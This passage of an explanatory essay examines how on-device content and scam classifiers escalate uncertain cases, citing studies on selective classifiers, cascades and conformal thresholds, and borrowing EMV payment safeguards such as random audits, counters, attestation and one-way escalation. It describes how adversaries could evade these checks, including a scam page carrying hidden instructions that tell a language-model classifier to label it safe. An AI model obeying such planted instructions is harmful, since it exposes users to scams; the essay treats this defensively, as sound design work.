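Without an exact quantity to limit, designers usually rely on the model's confidence. A selective classifier answers only when it is confident enough. In a cascade, a small model answers the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a larger one.

The number of errors that referral removes depends on how a small model's confidence ranks the cases. Suppose the model is right about 900 of 1,000 messages. Referring its 100 least confident answers removes every error if those are the 100 it got wrong, but only about 10 errors if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

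Real models fall short of the perfect order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the shortfall to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as a change in the inputs. They also find that calibration, a popular remedy, does little. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But if it lowers one message's score from 99 to 90 and another's from 90 to 75, their order stays the same, and so does the one referred first.

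In their tests on image classifiers, the most widely used form of calibration made the scores more accurate but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging changes the order. This would be awkward on a phone, which would have to run all five networks. Phones also tend to need small models, and in these tests the weaker models had larger shortfalls.

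Rabanser and Papernot count every error equally, which is a poor measure when scams are rare. If 100 of every million pages are scams, a model that labels every page harmless is 99.99 per cent accurate. A designer would need to test specifically whether low confidence identifies the missed scams.

Confidence can also fail when the inputs change. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested cascades on damaged photographs. The small model answered if its confidence was at least 70 per cent and otherwise referred the picture. On undamaged pictures from ten categories, the cascade was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the small model alone and 94 per cent for the large one. Damage caused three kinds of failure:

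- With light noise, the large model was still right 84 per cent of the time and the small one 67 per cent, but the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to its errors. Poor referral cost the cascade about 19 percentage points of accuracy.
- With heavy noise and 100 categories, both models were right less than 10 per cent of the time, so referral could not help.
- When pictures from the ten categories changed gradually over a sequence of frames, accuracy fell to between 80 and 85 per cent. The share of pictures referred fell too, from 51 per cent to between 34 and 39 per cent.

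Gradual change would be the hardest of these to notice in a deployed system. An operator who watched only the referral rate would see fewer doubtful cases and might conclude the inputs had become easier.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. With 100 categories, the cascade referred 79 per cent of undamaged pictures to the large model but reportedly used only a tenth of the large model's energy. That is hard to explain, because the referrals alone should have used almost eight tenths. The study doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. The damage was also random, whereas an adversary would look for changes that made the small model confident in a wrong answer.

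Training can improve referral but reduce accuracy. The cascades used a method from *Gatekeeper* (2025), which tunes the small model to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. This tuning puts less weight on being accurate in every case. In tests by Mitra and colleagues with ten categories, the cascade with the best referral order was right only 58 per cent of the time, less often than the small model before tuning.

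Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, found that setting the confidence threshold equal to the target share of reliable local answers, such as 90 per cent, did not dependably meet that target, partly because the small model was overconfident. In their system, the device answers with a short list of labels. The answer counts as unreliable if the server's model puts the probability that the list contains the right label below a chosen level, such as 80 per cent.

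Their alternative sets the cut-off using test cases that the server has already answered. The device ranks new cases together with these test cases, from least to most promising. It then moves up the ranking, setting new cases aside for referral, until the estimated share of failures among the remaining new cases is low enough.

Suppose there are 100 new cases and 500 test cases, and the operator tolerates a 10 per cent failure rate. When 60 new cases remain, 29 test cases on which the device is known to fail also remain. The estimated failure rate is (100 ÷ 501) × (29 + 1) ÷ 60, or just under 10 per cent, so the device answers those 60 new cases and refers the other 40.

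Huang and colleagues prove that this method meets the target on average, but they treat the server model's answers as correct, so the method does not catch errors that both models share. The proof also assumes that new cases resemble the test cases as closely as if they had all been shuffled together. A page designed to fool the local model breaks that assumption. Using the local model's confidence to decide when to escalate is therefore a reasonable way to save computing on ordinary inputs, but it is a weak defence against someone who chooses the inputs.

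### Random audits of passes

A random audit can find errors that the local model makes with full confidence, because it selects cases without using the model's score, just as a payment terminal can randomly select transactions without using the card's data, which may be forged.

If a classifier lets a million items through, and a stronger reviewer checks a random 1 per cent of them and finds no misses, there could still be about 300 misses in the million. Each missed item has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the audit, so the chance that *M* missed items all escape is 0.99 to the power of *M*, which stays above 5 per cent up to 298 items. The operator can therefore rule out 299 or more misses with 95 per cent confidence.

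This figure depends on the share of items audited and hardly at all on the total number of items. If the classifier let through 100 million items and a 1 per cent audit again found nothing, there could still be about 300 misses, although they would be a far smaller share of the total.

The same calculation applies to one person sending violating items that the local model passes. The chance that all of them have escaped the audit first falls just below half at the 69th item.

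| Share audited | Misses still possible after an audit finds none (95% confidence) | Item at which the sender's chance of having escaped falls below half | Items reviewed per million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 693rd | 1,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 69th | 10,000 |
| 5% | 58 | 14th | 50,000 |
| 10% | 28 | 7th | 100,000 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer recognised only half, a 1 per cent audit would be about as good as a 0.5 per cent one. Almost 600 misses would then be possible, and the sender's chance of escape would not fall below half until the 139th item.

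They also assume that the operator samples each item separately. If it instead audited every item on 1 per cent of devices, a single device responsible for all 300 misses would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping the audit.

Random audits also assume that the sender can't influence which items are selected. A thief doesn't control the shop's terminal, but someone sending illegal images may control the phone that selects items for audit. A server that already receives the content can make the selection itself. If the server doesn't receive the content, the phone could send it a hash of each item, a short code calculated from the content, and the server could later request a few items at random. The phone could not then substitute a harmless item without changing the hash. But modified software could have sent a harmless item's hash from the start, so this method would deter casual tampering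 more than a determined adversary.

Even a perfect audit may come too late. A thief who escapes referral for five payments below 50 takes less than 250, but each of the 68 items that a sender might get through could do serious harm. Once the audit picks an item, the sender can open another account, possibly for free. Random audits are therefore better at measuring a classifier's errors than at stopping a particular person.

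Under the EMV standard, terminals refer a larger share of payments near the floor limit, and an operator could likewise audit more of the items that only just pass. Suppose 50,000 of the million passes have scores near the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses, and the operator has capacity for 10,000 audits. Spreading the audits evenly across all passes would find one miss on average. Using 7,500 of them on the items near the threshold would find about 12.

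That gain disappears if an adversary can push scores down. If all 100 misses were among the low-scoring items, the remaining 2,500 audits would find only 0.26 misses on average, about a quarter of what uniform sampling would find. A thief who stays well below the floor limit takes less with each payment, but a low-scoring scam may do as much harm as a high-scoring one. An operator should therefore still audit a substantial share of low-scoring items.

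Audits also intrude more on privacy than payment referrals do. The issuer eventually receives a record of every card payment, so sending one online reveals little extra. If a million private messages contain 100 misses, a reviewer would read about 10,000 messages to find one. The operator could ask for volunteers, but people who send illegal content would not volunteer. Random audits are easier to justify for web pages, which are often public, than for telephone calls.

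### What a counter should force a device to check

Velocity checking works partly because a referral lets the issuer examine the card as well as the payment. When a thief's sixth purchase goes online, the issuer can check whether the owner has reported the card stolen, as it could with any of the thief's other purchases.

Sending every sixth message to a server reveals little about the others, and a sender who knows the count can make every sixth message harmless. Someone who sends 100 messages a day would also have about 17 of them examined, which is a large loss of privacy for such a weak check.

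A counter would be more useful if it forced a check on something that persists between items. A browser could query a server about a website's reputation after a set number of local passes, or stop relying on a local model that had gone too many days without an update. These checks would be closer in purpose to sending every chip card online from time to time.

The count also needs protection against resets. A genuine card keeps its counter in the chip, but a phone's owner may be able to reset a counter in ordinary storage by reinstalling the app. The server could instead record when each device last checked in, so erasing the phone's record would not help the owner.

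### One-way escalation

According to EMVCo, when a terminal decides to approve a chip payment offline, the card can still request online authorization or refuse the payment. But the card can't turn the terminal's request for online authorization into an offline approval.

EMVCo also protects terminals against forged cards whose issuer action codes are all zero, which could otherwise have every payment approved offline. It strongly recommends that the acquirer's own codes cover failed or missing data authentication. If a card has no online action code, the terminal treats every bit of that code as set, which makes online authorization more likely.

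A classifier can follow the same rules. The local model, a list of known scam sites and the user could each trigger a referral, and none could cancel another's. If the model crashed or returned no score, the device would refer the item. The rule against cancelling referrals would be particularly useful with a language model that reads untrusted text, because a scam page may contain hidden instructions to label it safe. If the browser had already triggered a referral because the page took over the keyboard, the false label could not stop it.

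Allowing any one of several checks to trigger a referral increases false alarms. If each of five independent checks wrongly refers 1 per cent of harmless items, together they refer 4.9 per cent. A needless payment referral usually causes a delay of a few seconds, but a needless referral of a private message exposes its contents. For private content, designers may need to limit how many checks can trigger a referral, or let some of them produce only a warning on the device.

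### Authenticated evidence and phones used as terminals

Each chip card has its own secret key, so somebody who extracts one can imitate only that card, which the issuer can block. But millions of devices may run the same classifier, so a scammer who extracts one copy can use it to prepare pages for all of them. In this respect, an extracted model is more like the secret key that Serge Humpich found. Giving each device a slightly different model might help, but models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

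A phone could still sign its classifier's reports with its own key. The signature would show which device sent a report and whether anyone had altered it on the way. But modified software could give the classifier a harmless message instead of the real one, and the signature would not reveal the substitution.

Cryptography can also provide evidence about the model itself. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The company first proves that its model produced certain predictions on an agreed set of test cases, then groups the predictions by confidence and proves that the calibration error in each group is below a public limit. An auditor can check the result without seeing the model's weights.

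This could help with detectors whose owners publish no error rates. But Rabanser and Papernot found that good calibration does not guarantee that a model refers the right cases. The proof guards against a dishonest company, but not against a phone's owner who has changed the software.

The payment industry faced a similar problem when merchants began to use ordinary phones as terminals. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Contactless Payments on COTS (CPoC) Security and Test Requirements* (2019) prohibited both offline approval and deferred authorization on such phones. In a related rule, the EMV standard exempts cardholder-controlled terminals from terminal risk management.

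The 2019 rules also required attestation, in which a server checks whether the phone and its payment app are still in an approved state. In the council's example, the app receives its payment keys only after this check. A separate monitoring system looks for suspicious activity. It must run at least partly outside the merchant's control, so that someone who controls the phone cannot switch it all off.

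The PCI Security Standards Council aimed to make attacks cost more than they could earn. It acknowledged that some attackers, such as those seeking publicity or working for a state, might spend more than an attack could earn. This exception matters more for content classifiers, because people often spread propaganda or abuse images for reasons other than profit.

The ban on offline payments did not last. Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC), a newer standard for phone terminals, supports them, according to the testing companies UL and Keysight. Jamieson's *MPoC and Mobile Updates* dates the standard's first version to November 2022. The PCI Security Standards Council says version 1.1 changed some of the requirements for offline storage and security. The industry evidently came to think it could manage the risk of offline payments on ordinary phones, though the rule change does not show how much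 fraud followed.

The payment precedent fits a classifier better when the phone's user wants the classifier to work. A merchant who may lose money on a bad offline payment has a reason to keep the phone secure, as does a person who wants protection from scams, but someone who wants to share illegal images would want to defeat the classifier. A server can refuse uploads from a phone that fails attestation, just as a payment system can withhold its keys, but this doesn't affect content that stays on the phone or is sent through another app.

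### Finding misses afterwards

Merchants have to submit their offline sales to be paid, so the issuer eventually receives a record of each one. Customers then see the payments on their bills and can dispute those they did not make. Nobody has a comparable reason to submit every message that a classifier let through.

Complaints can reveal some of the scams a classifier misses, because victims often discover that they have lost money. But two people who willingly exchange an abuse image will not report it, so a low number of complaints can mean either that the classifier misses little or that the people who know about its misses don't report them.

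Random audits can make complaints more informative. Suppose an audit finds 100 missed scams, 20 of which users had already reported. If users report 500 missed scams the next month, and they still report about a fifth, the total number missed is probably around 2,500. Without the audit, the operator would not know whether the 500 reports came from 600 missed scams or 50,000.

A phone could also recheck recent messages whenever it received a new model. This would find some of what the old model missed without sending anyone's messages to a server. It could help a victim who had been talking to a scammer for weeks but had not yet sent money. It would not take back an image that had already been shared, and an owner with something to hide could delete the messages before the recheck.

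### Who would pay for misses

Whoever sets a classifier's threshold may bear few of the losses from its mistakes, as with floor limits in the voucher era. A browser maker chooses the threshold, but users bear the losses from missed scams and owners of legitimate sites bear those from false warnings. The browser maker may lose users if the classifier makes too many mistakes, but only if they notice and can tell that another browser is better.

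Card networks can shift losses by contract because each loss is a sum of money on a known account. A browser company could similarly promise to compensate users for missed scams, up to a limit. It would also have to pay for false warnings, because if it paid only for missed scams, its cheapest policy would be to warn people about every page.

Compensation would be hard to administer because a scam may result from several failures. The browser may miss the page, the bank may approve the transfer, and the victim may ignore a warning from either. For harms such as the spread of abuse images, money would not repair the damage.

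A penalty based on a random audit would avoid some of these disputes. The company would pay if its audited miss rate exceeded an agreed level, and nobody would have to prove what caused each loss. Someone other than the company would need to choose and review the sample, because the company would have a financial reason not to find misses.
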